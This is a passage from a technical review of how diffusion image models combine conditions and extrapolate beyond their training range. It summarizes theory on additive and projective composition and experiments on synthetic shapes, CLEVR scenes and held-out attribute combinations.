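The argument no longer applies when both drugs act on the same quantity, or when one drug changes how the other works. The formula may then fail to give a probability distribution. For example, if a measurement has mean 0 in all three seen conditions, its variance could be 1 in the control and 4 under either drug alone. Inverse variances add when Gaussians are multiplied and subtract when they are divided, so the formula gives the combination an inverse variance of $\tfrac14+\tfrac14-1=-\tfrac12$. The resulting function grows without limit away from zero, so it cannot be a probability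 distribution. Data from the three seen conditions can therefore sometimes show that the assumption is false, but they cannot confirm that it is true.

### What the training data must contain

The additive form reaches some missing combinations and not others. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, work out which, mainly in order to build classifiers. They write each combination as a string of zeros and ones with one position for each label value. In the order red, blue, cube, sphere, the blue sphere is

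$$(0,1,0,1)=(0,1,1,0)+(1,0,0,1)-(1,0,1,0)$$

that is, blue cube plus red sphere minus red cube. Suppose that the true densities and the learned ones both have the additive form and agree on every seen combination. Mahajan and colleagues prove that they then also agree on every combination that is a weighted sum of seen ones, with weights that may be negative but must add up to 1. They also prove that the guarantee cannot extend any further. In a simulation much like the toy example, with four Gaussians at (±1, ±1) and one of them missing from training, their classifier recovered the missing group's region of the plane. A standard classifier drew only three regions.

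A small number of seen combinations may be enough to determine the rest. An additive model of the 3D Shapes scenes, whose six factors have 57 values in total, needs at least $57-6+1=52$ well-chosen combinations out of 480,000. For combinations drawn at random, Mahajan and colleagues show that $2c(md+d\log d)$ draws suffice with probability above $1-1/c$, where $m$ labels take $d$ values each and $d$ is large enough. With six labels of ten values and $c=10$, the formula gives about 1,660 draws from a million combinations. These figures assume exact densities for the seen combinations, and the model still needs enough examples of each one to learn its density.

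Seeing every value is necessary but not enough to determine unseen combinations. If the training data contain only red cubes and blue spheres, every colour and shape occurs, but the difference between the two groups could come entirely from colour or entirely from shape. Gaudi and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that training cover every value and that each seen combination have a seen neighbour differing in one attribute. But with four colours and four shapes, training could meet both conditions by covering every pairing of the first two colours with the first two shapes, and of the last two with the last two. The additive form would then leave the eight pairings across the two blocks undetermined, because the blocks share no colour or shape.

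The additive form also excludes interactions in which one label changes the effect of another. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) allows such interactions if they appear elsewhere in the training data. Under its theorem, a model can generate "peacock eating rice" if and only if it has learned the interaction from another example, such as "chicken eating rice". An interaction that depends on fewer factors carries over to more combinations.

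For images built from separate parts, overlap can mean something quite literal. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, study functions that turn a description of each part into an image:

$$f(z_1,\dots,z_K)=C\big(\varphi_1(z_1),\dots,\varphi_K(z_K)\big)$$

Each $\varphi_k$ draws one part, and $C$ assembles them. In their running example the parts are two sprites, small figures that vary in position, shape, size and colour, and $C$ places one in front of the other. They prove that a model with the same $C$ that fits the training combinations exactly also fits every new combination of seen parts, under some technical assumptions and two conditions on the data. Every value of every part must occur in training, and the examples that contain a given part must together show all of it. If the two sprites always sit close together, the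 front one always hides some of the back one, and the model cannot learn any region that is hidden in every training image.

They trained models on 100,000 images in which, roughly, one sprite kept a fixed base configuration while the other varied. They measured reconstruction with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect images and 0 for a model that always outputs the average image. A single network with no separate parts scored 0.95 on combinations of the kind it had seen but −0.50 over all combinations. It scored 0.93 when trained on random samples from all combinations, so it had enough capacity. A model with one network per sprite and the correct rule for assembling them scored 0.96 on the kind it had seen and 0.95 over all combinations.

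The structured model did worse when the data violated the conditions. When the training data omitted a range of configurations for one sprite, the model's overall score fell to 0.90, with the errors confined to that range. When the two sprites were nearly alike in every training image, the score fell to 0.59 and varied widely between runs. But the conditions are not strictly necessary. When Wiedemer and colleagues gave each sprite a transparency channel, no training set could satisfy the second condition, yet the model still scored 0.98.

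### Projective composition

Multiplying densities can fail for clean images. An image of two objects has zero density under any distribution of one-object images, so a product of such distributions can never produce it. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines successful composition differently. It pairs each distribution $p_i$ with a function $\Pi_i$ that extracts the aspect to keep, such as the style of an image or the pixels around one location. A distribution $\hat p$ is a projective composition if, for every $i$, $\Pi_i(x)$ has the same distribution whether $x$ comes from $\hat p$ or from $p_i$. For example, an oil painting of a particular dog should match oil paintings in style and photographs of the dog in content, and no model needs to have seen such a painting.

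The simplest case divides the pixels into separate blocks. Bradley and colleagues call a set of distributions factorised conditionals if each $p_i$ controls its own block $M_i$ and otherwise matches a background distribution $p_b$, in which all the blocks are independent. Everything outside block $M_i$ then cancels in the ratio $p_i/p_b$, which leaves

$$p_b(x)\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_b(x)}\cdots\frac{p_k(x)}{p_b(x)}=p_b(x_{M_b})\;p_1(x_{M_1})\cdots p_k(x_{M_k})$$

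where $k$ is the number of conditions and $M_b$ contains the pixels that none of them controls. This is the reference-cell identity with the background as the reference. Diffusion noise acts on each pixel separately, so the factorisation survives at every noise level, and the sum of scores is exact throughout sampling. The noise also gives every image a positive density, so the ratios are well defined.

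Bradley and colleagues tested this on CLEVR, a synthetic dataset of scenes with simple three-dimensional objects, by combining the scores for up to nine locations. Each condition was an image of a single object at a fixed location, and the background was an empty scene. The sampler could place several objects correctly, but the images degraded as more objects were added, because crowded objects shadow and hide one another. When they kept the same conditions but replaced the empty background with the distribution of images of one object at a random location, which amounts to using the single-label identity, the sampler often produced no objects.

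The unconditional distribution, an average over all the training images, can still serve as the background if those images are cluttered. When each training image held up to five objects and the condition gave the location of one of them, the unconditional distribution looked much like a collection of independent objects. The sampler could then generate images with more than five objects, though with visible flaws at high counts. This may explain why the single-label formula often works for text-to-image models, whose training images often contain many objects.

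Conditions such as style affect every pixel, so they cannot be confined to separate blocks of pixels. Bradley and colleagues prove that the composed distribution is still correct if some invertible transformation of the image separates the conditions, even if nobody knows the transformation. They do not prove that a diffusion sampler can draw from that distribution. In their colour tests, the method could combine yellow objects with blue, cyan or magenta ones, but not with brown, grey, green or red ones. Yellow differs from the grey background mainly in the blue channel, and the method worked when the other colour's images had the same distribution in that channel as the background. More elaborate samplers did not fix the pairs that failed.

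### Scores that depend on few pixels and few conditions

In all these tests a user adds scores explicitly. Most systems instead give one network all the conditions at once, and Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, asks when such a network can handle unseen combinations. The paper defines a conditional projective composition as a distribution in which each condition $c_j$ controls its own block of pixels $M_j$, independently of the rest:

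$$p(x\mid c_1,\dots,c_K)=p(x_{\text{rest}}\mid\varnothing)\prod_j p(x_{M_j}\mid c_j)$$

It also defines a local conditional score, whose value at each pixel depends only on some of the pixels and some of the conditions. Bradley proves that a distribution has the product form exactly when, at every noise level, its score at a pixel in block $M_j$ depends only on the pixels in $M_j$ and the condition $c_j$.

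In one direction, the logarithm of the product is a sum, and differentiating it with respect to one pixel removes every term that does not contain that pixel. Only the block's own pixels and condition remain. For the converse, take pixel $i$ in one block and pixel $k$ in another. If the score at $i$ does not depend on $x_k$, then

$$\frac{\partial^2\log p}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_k}=0$$

for every such pair. The log density must then be a sum of separate functions, one for each block, and exponentiating it gives the product.

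If a single network's score has this local form, any training image with condition $c_j$ trains the network to fill block $M_j$, whatever the other conditions were, so seen combinations can determine unseen ones. The theorem does not show that training will find such a score. Bradley also shows that a distribution close to the product form has a score close to a local one, and that noise brings it closer still. That could help with layout, which a sampler settles early, when the noise is high.

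### Drawing more objects than the training images contained

Bradley tested the idea by training networks on CLEVR images of one to three objects and then using them to generate images with more. Every network had the same basic architecture with 124 million weights and was trained on 500,000 distinct images for each object count, and sampling used no guidance. The networks differed only in how they received the object locations. One version marked every object on a 16 × 16 grid laid over the image, another marked a single randomly chosen object on the same grid, and a third listed the coordinates of all the objects in randomly chosen slots.

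The table gives the largest number of locations each model could handle, judged by a classifier that counts up to ten objects. The criterion was lenient. At every number up to the one reported, a model had to draw the requested number of objects at least half the time and come within two of it at least 90% of the time.

| Objects per training image | Grid, all marked | Grid, one marked | List | Grid, one marked, locality enforced | List, locality enforced |
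|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | not tested |
| 1–3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–5 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 10 | not tested |

With the grid that marked every object, a model trained on at most three objects could draw seven, and 79% of its images for seven locations contained exactly seven. The model given the same information as a list did not generalize beyond three. When trained on at most five objects, it generalized to six only on a generous reading, since about 40% of its images contained six or more. The model given the grid that marked one object failed almost completely, and its scores may be slightly too high because the classifier also counts objects at locations that were not requested.

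No standard model trained on images of single objects could draw two. The training images fit "draw one object per mark" and "always draw exactly one object" equally well, just as the three seen Gaussians fit any value of $\delta$. Bradley tested one of these models with no mark, and it still drew exactly one object.

To measure locality, Bradley removed one location at a time and recorded how much the network's prediction changed at each location. In the successful grid model, the prediction at each location depended mainly on that location's own mark when the noise was high. The two failing models lacked this pattern. Across several models at different stages of training, those with more local responses also generalized to counts further beyond those in training.

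Bradley also enforced locality to test whether it causes the success or only correlates with it. The modified network processes overlapping patches of 40 × 40 pixels from a 128 × 128 image, and each patch receives only its own position and the marks inside it. With the same data and the same single mark that had failed before, the limit rose from 2 to 9. Trained only on one-object images, the local network could draw five objects, although some merged into each other. The failure returned when Bradley enlarged the patches to the size of the whole image. This is good evidence that locality made the difference in this dataset, where nearby pixels and nearby marks are the relevant ones.

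Enforcing locality in the list model raised the number of objects it could draw to at least twelve, but it often put them in the wrong places. Its placement was poor even for the one to three objects it had trained on. Its limit of 9 is also doubtful, because only about 43% of its images for nine locations contained nine or more objects.

The evidence is weaker for conditions that don't specify a location. A model trained on one to five objects and given only their colours could handle seven colours, but this result relied on a looser threshold of 25% and a hand count of 64 images. Bradley also examined SDXL, a released text-to-image model, with a prompt that asked for a horse between a dog on its left and a cat on its right. Each word's influence on the prediction was about the same at different places in the image, and the model rarely put all three animals where the prompt asked.

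Inside SDXL's network, activations were more similar for two animals or two art styles (cosine similarity 0.41 to 0.47) than for an animal and a style (0.27 to 0.33). If the conditions were fully separate, the similarity between categories would be zero. Similarity within categories was also only 1.4 to 1.6 times the similarity between them, hardly more than the ratio of 1.42 that Bradley found in the pixels, so this is weak evidence that the network separates the concepts internally.

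Because SDXL's training data are not public, Bradley repeated the test on a model trained on 50 million Flickr images with known captions. A keyword search found no captions describing a cow jumping over a candlestick, but the model generated some plausible images of one.

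## Experiments on single values outside the training range

Learning how colour and shape combine does not help a model draw a circle larger than any it trained on. Sethi and colleagues studied such requests with their synthetic shapes, in a set-up they call the Visual Generative Lab. A program draws each training image from explicit numbers and each model trains from scratch, so they know exactly which values lie outside the model's training range.

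### How the Visual Generative Lab works

Each single-value experiment varies one property and gives its value to the model as a number. The properties are a circle's radius, a circle's position, an arrow's direction and the number of circles. The 10,000 training images measure 64 × 64 pixels and cover the trained values evenly, which gives 625 images for each radius but only about 10 for each position. The model is a 22-million-parameter transformer that removes noise directly from the pixels, and sampling uses no guidance.

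The model draws 20 images for each requested value, and the rules described earlier score them. The rules accept every correctly drawn image in these tests, so low scores do not come from rejecting good images. Sethi and colleagues repeated each experiment with three random seeds (ten for rotation), which change the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights, but not the data. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds for values outside the training range.

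| Property | Trained on | Tested outside on | Trained values | Values in between | Values outside | Copying the nearest trained value, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (radius) | 5–20 px | 1–4 and 21–30 px | 100 | 96.8 | 51.5 ± 7.5 | 7.1 |
| Position | up to 18 px from the centre, each way | 4.6 or 5.8 px beyond that square | 100 | 97.4 | 29.7 ± 16.8 | 0 |
| Rotation | 45°–315° | the remaining angles | 100 | 100 | 68.0 ± 28.9 | 11.2 |
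| Count | 2–7 | 0, 1, 8 and 9 | 100 | none exist | 52.5 ± 34.5 | 0 |

For position and angle, the scores on values between the trained ones are weak evidence of interpolation, because the trained values lie so close together that copying the nearest one would also score 100%. For size, copying would score about 70%, so the 96.8% is evidence of interpolation.

### How far beyond the range the models reach

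For size, every seed drew at least half of its circles correctly up to radius 24 and failed from radius 27 up. For small circles, every seed succeeded at radius 3 and failed at radius 1. The models therefore work to about 4 pixels above the training range and 2 below it. Circles that are too large come out squarish. The scoring rule allows a radius error of about 5%, which is more than a pixel at radius 25 but only 0.15 pixels at radius 3, so the lower limit may partly reflect a stricter test.

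The size experiment centres its circles, so the ring between 20 and 25 pixels from the centre is background in every training image. To draw a circle of radius 24, the network has to apply what it learned about edges closer to the centre. The limits also shift with the training range. In single runs, a model trained on radii 9–16 succeeded from 5 to 18, one trained on 5–20 succeeded from 3 to 24, and one trained on 11–26 succeeded from 7 to at least 32. The canvas therefore does not set the limit.

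The model fails sooner on position, with accuracy of 49% at 4.6 pixels outside the trained square and 11% at 5.8 pixels. At the farthest positions, it draws the circle too far inward and sometimes leaves a small extra fragment.

The percentages for different properties are hard to compare because each depends on how far outside the training range the test goes. When Sethi and colleagues stopped the size test at radius 25 instead of 30, accuracy was about 77%. They also compared properties at equal distances outside the range, measured as a fraction of the range's width. Up to one sixth of the width, size scored 100% on every seed, rotation 68.0% and position 29.7%. Count has no score at that distance because the nearest untrained counts are a fifth of the width away.

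The results for count are also the least stable. One of the three seeds failed on every count outside the training range except 0. The model that Sethi and colleagues examined most closely usually drew 1, 8 and 9 circles correctly, but drew one to three when asked for 0. These models received the count as a single number. Bradley's grid model, which went from three objects to seven, instead received a mark for each object, so drawing seven was closer to repeating what it already did for three.

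### Identical training scores, different extrapolation

The ten rotation runs used the same data and schedule, and their average errors inside the training range were all between 0.24° and 0.37°. Outside that range, four runs had average errors below 2°, three had errors of 8° to 15°, and three had errors of 43° to 59°. With only ten runs, the true rate of failures as severe as the last three could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The worst failures occurred within about 15° of 0°, the direction farthest from the training data, where one failed model drew X-shaped blobs instead of arrows.

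The spacing of the trained angles also matters. A model trained on nine angles 30° apart, from 45° to 285°, scored 14.7% on angles outside that range. Its range ends earlier, which makes the task harder, but even within 10° of its range it scored 70.5%, compared with 99.2% for models trained on every degree. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) describes a similar pattern in networks that recognise handwritten digits. Three kinds of network were trained on data that lacked one digit in its upright pose but included the other digits at every sampled angle. They recognised the missing pose well only if there were enough sampled angles.

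Bharthulwar, Keller and colleagues report in *From Extrapolation to Generalization* that diffusion models conditioned on the rotation angle kept errors low on synthetic two-dimensional tasks even when 300° of the circle was missing from the training data. Models without the condition failed badly. The researchers argue that conditioning splits the problem into a separate one for each angle, so the network only has to learn how the output varies along the circle. Extrapolation was harder with the Visual Generative Lab's arrows, where a model trained on densely sampled angles from one half of the circle had an average error of 44.5° on the other half.

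### More data and larger networks

Sethi and colleagues trained the baseline on 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 images, with about the same number of training steps each time. On the easier version of the test, size accuracy went from 77.6% to 80.4%, position from 67.7% to 73.5% and rotation from 81.2% to 64.2%. All three changes were within the variation between seeds. Count accuracy stayed near 15%, but this result is not very informative, because in this variant the model trained on 10,000 images drew only about 55% of its trained counts correctly.

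The pattern also holds at a larger scale and for a different kind of condition. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on simulated videos of moving balls. The condition is the first three frames, which show the ball's speed and size, and the model generates the rest. For a ball moving at constant speed, their 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million videos had a speed error of 0.012 inside the training range, close to the 0.010 measured on the simulator's own videos. Outside the range, the error was 0.427. A mid-sized model had outside errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 with 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, so a hundredfold increase in data produced no steady improvement.

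Kang and colleagues also found signs that the models imitate the nearest training example. They trained on fast balls moving right, then added mirrored copies that moved left. When the opening frames showed a slow ball moving right, the model trained with mirrored copies sometimes made it reverse direction. When the training data lacked a wide band of middle speeds, generated balls drifted toward the fast or slow speeds on either side. Once the band was narrow, the models interpolated correctly for most speeds. For collisions, errors were small when training data surrounded the missing combination of speeds, and large when the combination lay beyond the outer edge of the data.

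Mathematics explains why more examples from the same range may not help. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, consider two rules that are nearly the same inside the training range and diverge outside it. Suppose the rules differ by $\varepsilon$ on average within the range, and that measurement noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that, from $n$ examples within the range, no method can be sure of picking the right rule with probability above

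$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% of $\sigma$, the limit is 69% with 10,000 examples and 92% with 80,000. But there is always another rival that fits the range more closely. For one that differs by 0.1% of $\sigma$, 80,000 examples give at most 56%, hardly better than guessing. A few examples just past the edge are more useful, because the rules separate there. The theorem is about predicting one number from another, but a drawn circle is also a function of its requested radius, and the ten rotation runs look like a case of it: they agree on the trained angles and disagree elsewhere.

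### How the number enters the network

If the training data do not determine how a model behaves outside the training range, the network's design does, including how it encodes the number. The baseline uses a linear embedding, which multiplies the value by learned weights and passes the result through a small network. A sinusoidal embedding turns the value into sines and cosines at many frequencies, and a rotary embedding rotates a learned vector by angles proportional to the value. Size accuracy outside the range was 51.5% with the linear embedding, 7.1% with the sinusoidal one and 9.9% with the rotary one.

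A linear embedding keeps radii in order along a smooth path, so radius 21 lies just past radius 20 and what the network learned about moving along the path can still apply. Sethi and colleagues found that the sinusoidal embedding follows a longer, winding path. At radius 25, it gives the network a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar values. The fastest sine and cosine repeat every $2\pi \approx 6.3$ pixels, so they have the same values as at radius 18.7, while the slowest ones change steadily and have values that never occurred in training.

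Theory gives a reason to expect such continuation. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied simple networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. They proved that, outside the training data, the output of a very wide two-layer network approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. In their experiments, this happened almost immediately beyond the data. Such a network can extrapolate a linear target if the training data cover enough directions, but it cannot extrapolate most curved targets. The result does not transfer directly to image generators, which use smoother units. A network of smooth units can also extrapolate differently from a single unit. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a network of GELUs, a common smooth type, diverged on both sides, although a single GELU flattens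 out on one.

Angles are periodic, and the baseline encodes them as $(\sin\theta,\cos\theta)$, so 0° and 360° are the same input. The missing angles therefore form one gap in a circle, with training data on both sides. With the raw angle, the training range would have two separate open ends. Aguilar and colleagues showed how much this can matter by training a network on $f(x)=\sin x$ for $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ and testing it between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. Inside the training range, the error was 0.3% with either $x$ or $(\sin x,\cos x)$ as the input. Outside it, the error was 155.9% with $x$ and 0.3% with $(\sin x,\cos x)$.

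In their experiment, every test point lands on a part of the circle that the training data cover, so extrapolation becomes interpolation. The arrows benefit only partly, because $\cos\theta$ never rises above 0.71 over the trained angles and an arrow at 0° requires 1. The network still has to extrapolate in $\cos\theta$, which may be why only some runs succeed.

Using a periodic input assumes that the function being learned repeats, which can be wrong. A polynomial can match the sine to within about 1% between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. If the data had come from that polynomial, the periodic input would have produced errors of nearly 100% outside that range. In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026), a network with sinusoidal inputs did worse than a plain one at extrapolating the non-periodic free energy of a model magnet.

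Removing the numerical order altogether reduces accuracy on untrained values the most. When Sethi and colleagues replaced each number with a sentence and passed it through a frozen text encoder, the model still drew every trained size and angle correctly. But accuracy fell from 96.8% to 13.3% on sizes between the trained ones, and to zero on sizes outside the training range. This was a single run with one encoder, but it suggests that a model can reproduce trained sizes perfectly while treating them as unrelated labels.

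### Other design choices

The next table gives accuracy outside the range when one design choice changes and the rest stay as in the baseline.

| Change | Size | Rotation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 51.5 | 68.0 | 52.5 |
| Sinusoidal embedding | 7.1 | 26.6 | 20.4 |
| Rotary embedding | 9.9 | 38.1 | 36.3 |
| Condition enters through AdaLN | 31.0 | 58.5 | 72.5 |
| Compressed (latent) images | 7.1 | 21.2 | 48.8 |
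| U-Net architecture | 21.2 | 11.2 | 79.6 |
| 306 million parameters | 44.5 | 62.0 | 72.1 |

The U-Net, an older convolutional design, was best at counting, but on rotation it scored the same as copying the nearest trained angle. AdaLN raised position accuracy from 29.7% to 61.5% but lowered size accuracy. Flow matching did worse than the baseline on all four properties, scoring 51.0% on rotation, for example. The 306-million-parameter network had higher averages for position and count, but not for size or rotation. Results varied so much between seeds that differences of about ten points mean little.

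Some of the gap between latent and pixel models comes from how finely the model divides the image. Many image generators first compress the image with a separate network, and here that left the model only 16 patches, against 1,024 in pixel space. With 64 patches, the latent model's accuracy on sizes outside the training range rose from 7.1% to 36.1%, though its results on rotation did not improve. At a resolution of 128 × 128, a latent model with 64 patches matched the pixel models on size and position.

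Classifier-free guidance did not remove the limit either. In a model trained for it, moderate guidance raised the largest successful radius from 22 to 24, but a scale of 10 or more reduced accuracy on sizes outside the training range to below 10%. Across the designs, accuracy on interpolated values only weakly predicted accuracy outside the range (rank correlations were at most 0.30 in absolute value for the two properties where Sethi and colleagues could compute them), so comparing designs only on requests within the range gives a developer little basis for choosing one that extrapolates.

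### When one of several conditions leaves its range

Users usually set several conditions at once, so an out-of-range value for one could also make the model get the others wrong. Sethi and colleagues trained a model on size, position, shape and colour together, using 75% of the possible combinations. They then set one property to a value outside its training range and kept the rest inside theirs. The table shows the share of images in which each property was correct.

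| Request | Size | Position | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values in range, new combination | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Size out of range | 54.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Position out of range | 79.5 | 0 | 32.0 | 100 |

A size outside the training range reduces only the accuracy of size, whereas a position outside the range also reduces the accuracy of size and shape. The drop could be larger in models with two conditions, where size accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 8.9% and the accuracy of an arrow's direction fell from 100% to 54.4%, with large differences between seeds. Colour remained accurate in every case.

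Malformed objects may explain why an out-of-range position reduced accuracy on size, shape and direction more than on color. In the four-condition model, 65% of the images with an out-of-range position contained a malformed object that matched no shape. Such an object can still be the right color, but size, shape and direction depend on a clean outline. Of two models with three conditions, one produced malformed objects in 55% of these images and had a shape accuracy of 20.4%, while the other produced them in 13% and had a shape accuracy of 59.9%. The requested position was also 7 pixels past the training range, where even the model trained only on positions had mostly failed.

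When given an angle outside the training range, the two-condition models placed the arrow correctly every time but almost always pointed it in the nearest trained direction. Unlike the models in the single-value experiment, they had trained on only four angles and received the angle in a form that is not periodic. Both differences probably contributed to the error.

### What drawn shapes can and cannot show

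Because Sethi and colleagues use synthetic images, they can be certain that a radius of 25 never occurred in training, which would be hard to establish with photographs. They also change one design choice at a time, so they can attribute a difference in results to that choice, subject to the noise between seeds. The training data of a released text-to-image model are unknown, so a correct picture may only mean that something similar was in the data.

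The exact percentages, however, are specific to this set-up. On images with textured backgrounds and shading, accuracy on sizes outside the training range fell from 77.3% to 56.9%. Rotation accuracy rose from 66.0% to 86.3%, but this rise is within the variation between seeds. At 128 × 128 pixels, size accuracy was similar to before, and some rotation runs again succeeded while others failed. Counting depended heavily on how the circles were laid out. With well-separated circles on a regular lattice and three times as much training, the model learned every trained count. With larger circles at random positions, it could not learn even the trained counts.

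The shapes also have no context. In a photograph, an object's size is related to its distance, its surroundings and which of its parts are visible, and a large model has been trained on many other objects at many sizes. Extrapolation could be easier in this setting, because the model may have learned from other objects what an unusual size looks like, or harder, because the surroundings and visible parts have to change along with the size. Experiments on a single circle cannot show which is the case.

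## Experiments that hold out combinations of labels

A model can also fail when every requested value lies well inside its training range, because it never saw those values together. To test for this, Sethi and colleagues trained models on some combinations of two attributes and requested the others. Every value appeared in at least one training combination, so a failure could not come from an unfamiliar colour or size.

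### More combinations against more images of each

The main experiment used the grid of four shapes and eight colours. The models trained on 8, 16 or 24 of its 32 combinations, with 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 training images divided evenly among them. Each seen combination therefore had between 208 images (5,000 over 24 combinations) and 1,875 (15,000 over 8). A generated image passed only if both its colour and its shape were right.

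With the total number of images fixed, accuracy on the held-out combinations rose with coverage, even though each seen combination then had fewer images. Tripling the number of images at a given coverage brought no consistent gain. It also tripled the training steps, because every run made 1,000 passes over its data. With 10,000 images and 75% coverage, the models drew every held-out combination correctly.

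The toy example with the missing blue spheres suggests that this is because a new combination constrains how colour and shape interact, which more examples of the seen groups could not determine.

### How many combinations each value needs

Sethi and colleagues then varied the size of the grid, using 4 or 8 shapes and 8 or 16 colours, with about 15,000 training images each time. The table gives the accuracy on held-out combinations and the smallest number of combinations that could determine all the rest under the additive form described earlier, which is the number of shapes plus the number of colours minus one.

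| Shapes × colours | Coverage | Training combinations | Additive minimum | Combinations per shape | Held-out accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | 25% | 8 | 11 | 2 | 38.4 ± 38.4 |
| 8 × 8 | 25% | 16 | 15 | 2 | 42.0 ± 25.2 |
| 4 × 16 | 25% | 16 | 19 | 4 | 59.1 ± 1.9 |
| 4 × 8 | 50% | 16 | 11 | 4 | 89.6 ± 18.0 |
| 8 × 8 | 50% | 32 | 15 | 4 | 100 |
| 8 × 16 | 25% | 32 | 23 | 4 | 100 (one run) |
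| Six other settings | 50% or 75% | 24–96 | 11–23 | 6–12 | 100 |

Accuracy was near 40% when each shape appeared in an average of two training combinations, between 59% and 100% at four, and 100% at six or more. The total number of training combinations predicts accuracy about as well as the number per shape ($R^2$ of 0.60 against 0.62), and twelve settings are too few to tell which matters. The percentage of combinations included in training predicts accuracy less well ($R^2$ of 0.49).

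The additive minimum also fits the pattern, since the three lowest scores came from the two settings below it and the one just above it. With 8 combinations for 8 colours, every colour occurs with exactly one shape, so the additive form determines none of the 24 missing pairs, however many images there are. The same is true of the grid with 16 colours and 16 combinations. The networks still got 38% and 59% of these requests right, where random choice would give about 3% or less, so something in their design lets them generalise further than additivity guarantees. This generalisation is unreliable, though, since the spread between runs in the smallest setting was as large as the average.

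Results depended more on how many combinations were missing than on which ones. For the 4 × 8 grid at 50% coverage, Sethi and colleagues trained one model on each of five random sets of combinations. Four models scored 100% and the other scored 87.5%. Scores from three runs that differed only in their random seed ranged from 68.8% to 100%.

Image classifiers behave similarly. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks to recognise two attributes at once while withholding some pairs of values. Accuracy dropped by 60–80% on unseen pairs, even with four times as many images of the training pairs. This test is less informative than it looks because it used three values per attribute and paired each value with only one other. The two attributes were therefore perfectly confounded, and more images of the same pairs could not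 separate them.

Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen pairs reached 60–80% when the training data covered between a quarter and three quarters of the possible pairs, and passed 90% on most datasets beyond that. They also prove that two pairings per value are enough to generalize to unseen pairs if the network represents an image as the sum of one vector for each attribute value, and these vectors are sufficiently independent. But their networks came close to such a representation only at high coverage, so learning it takes many more than two pairings per value.

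When the data confound two attributes, a network has to rely on one of them, and which one is not random. Kang and colleagues trained video models on red balls and blue squares, then gave them opening frames showing a red square. The square could turn into a ball immediately after those frames. In tests on pairs of attributes, the models prioritised colour, then size, then speed, then shape.

### Pairs of attributes that differ in difficulty

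Sethi and colleagues also tested eight pairs of attributes on small grids. For each pair, the table shows the attribute with the lower accuracy at 75% coverage, or one of the two if they tied. Each figure is a mean over six seeds.

| Pair | Attribute scored | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and position | Colour | 97.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2 | 98.0 | 100 |
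| Position and size | Size | 46.3 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100 |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6 | 73.8 | 100 |
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2 | 37.7 | 97.4 |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2 | 50.5 | 72.3 |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

These percentages reflect both coverage and quantity, because every training combination received the same number of images, so a model with higher coverage also had more images and more training steps. The coverage figures are also nominal, because Sethi and colleagues added combinations until every value was present. For colour and shape, "25%" meant 11 of the 32 combinations. The model trained on those 11, with only about 3,400 images in total, scored over 93% on each attribute, far better than the model trained on 8 combinations with 15,000 images in the earlier table. The two experiments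 differ in other small ways, but three extra combinations seem to have helped more than 11,000 extra images.

For combinations of colour and count, accuracy improved with coverage, but not smoothly. Count accuracy stayed at about 38% until coverage reached 75%, and at 25% coverage the results varied widely across the six seeds (a standard deviation of 42 points).

The models failed to combine shape with count at every coverage level. Count accuracy was 69.6%, 83.7% and 46.4% at the three levels, and shape accuracy never rose above 14%. In 79% of the images at 75% coverage, neighbouring objects merged into one blob. The objects were about 10 pixels wide and their centres 12.5 pixels apart, which left little room for error. The scoring rule marks the shape of any merged blob as wrong, so the 10% shape accuracy partly measures how often objects touch, and does not mean that the model drew triangles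 when asked for squares. But the same models scored 100% on the combinations they had trained on, so they could keep objects apart when the pairing was familiar. The grid has only 12 combinations, which leaves three for testing at 75% coverage.

Combinations of size and shape are hard because they don't fit the additive form. The "radius" label means something different for each shape. For a radius $r$, a square covers $4r^2$ pixels, a circle about $3.1r^2$, a diamond $2r^2$ and a triangle about $1.7r^2$. A model that has learned what radius 12 means for squares still has to learn it for triangles. At 75% coverage, most images with size errors had the right shape, and two thirds of all size errors were triangles of radius 12 drawn about 8% too large, when the rule allows about 5%. Recognition models have the same weakness. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*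 (2025) found that almost no architecture could generalise to unseen pairs of shape and size across the datasets that contained both.

### Ten-by-ten grids with several objects

*When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on scenes with more than one object. Its dataset, MOSAIC, contains rendered three-dimensional scenes seen from above, in which no object hides another. It has three tasks, and each pairs two labels that can take ten values each. In colour binding, a scene contains one sphere and one cube, and each can have any of ten colours. In counting, it contains one to ten spheres that share a colour. In spatial relations, a coloured sphere lies in one of ten directions from a brown one. Each direction covers 18°, with an 18° gap before the next.

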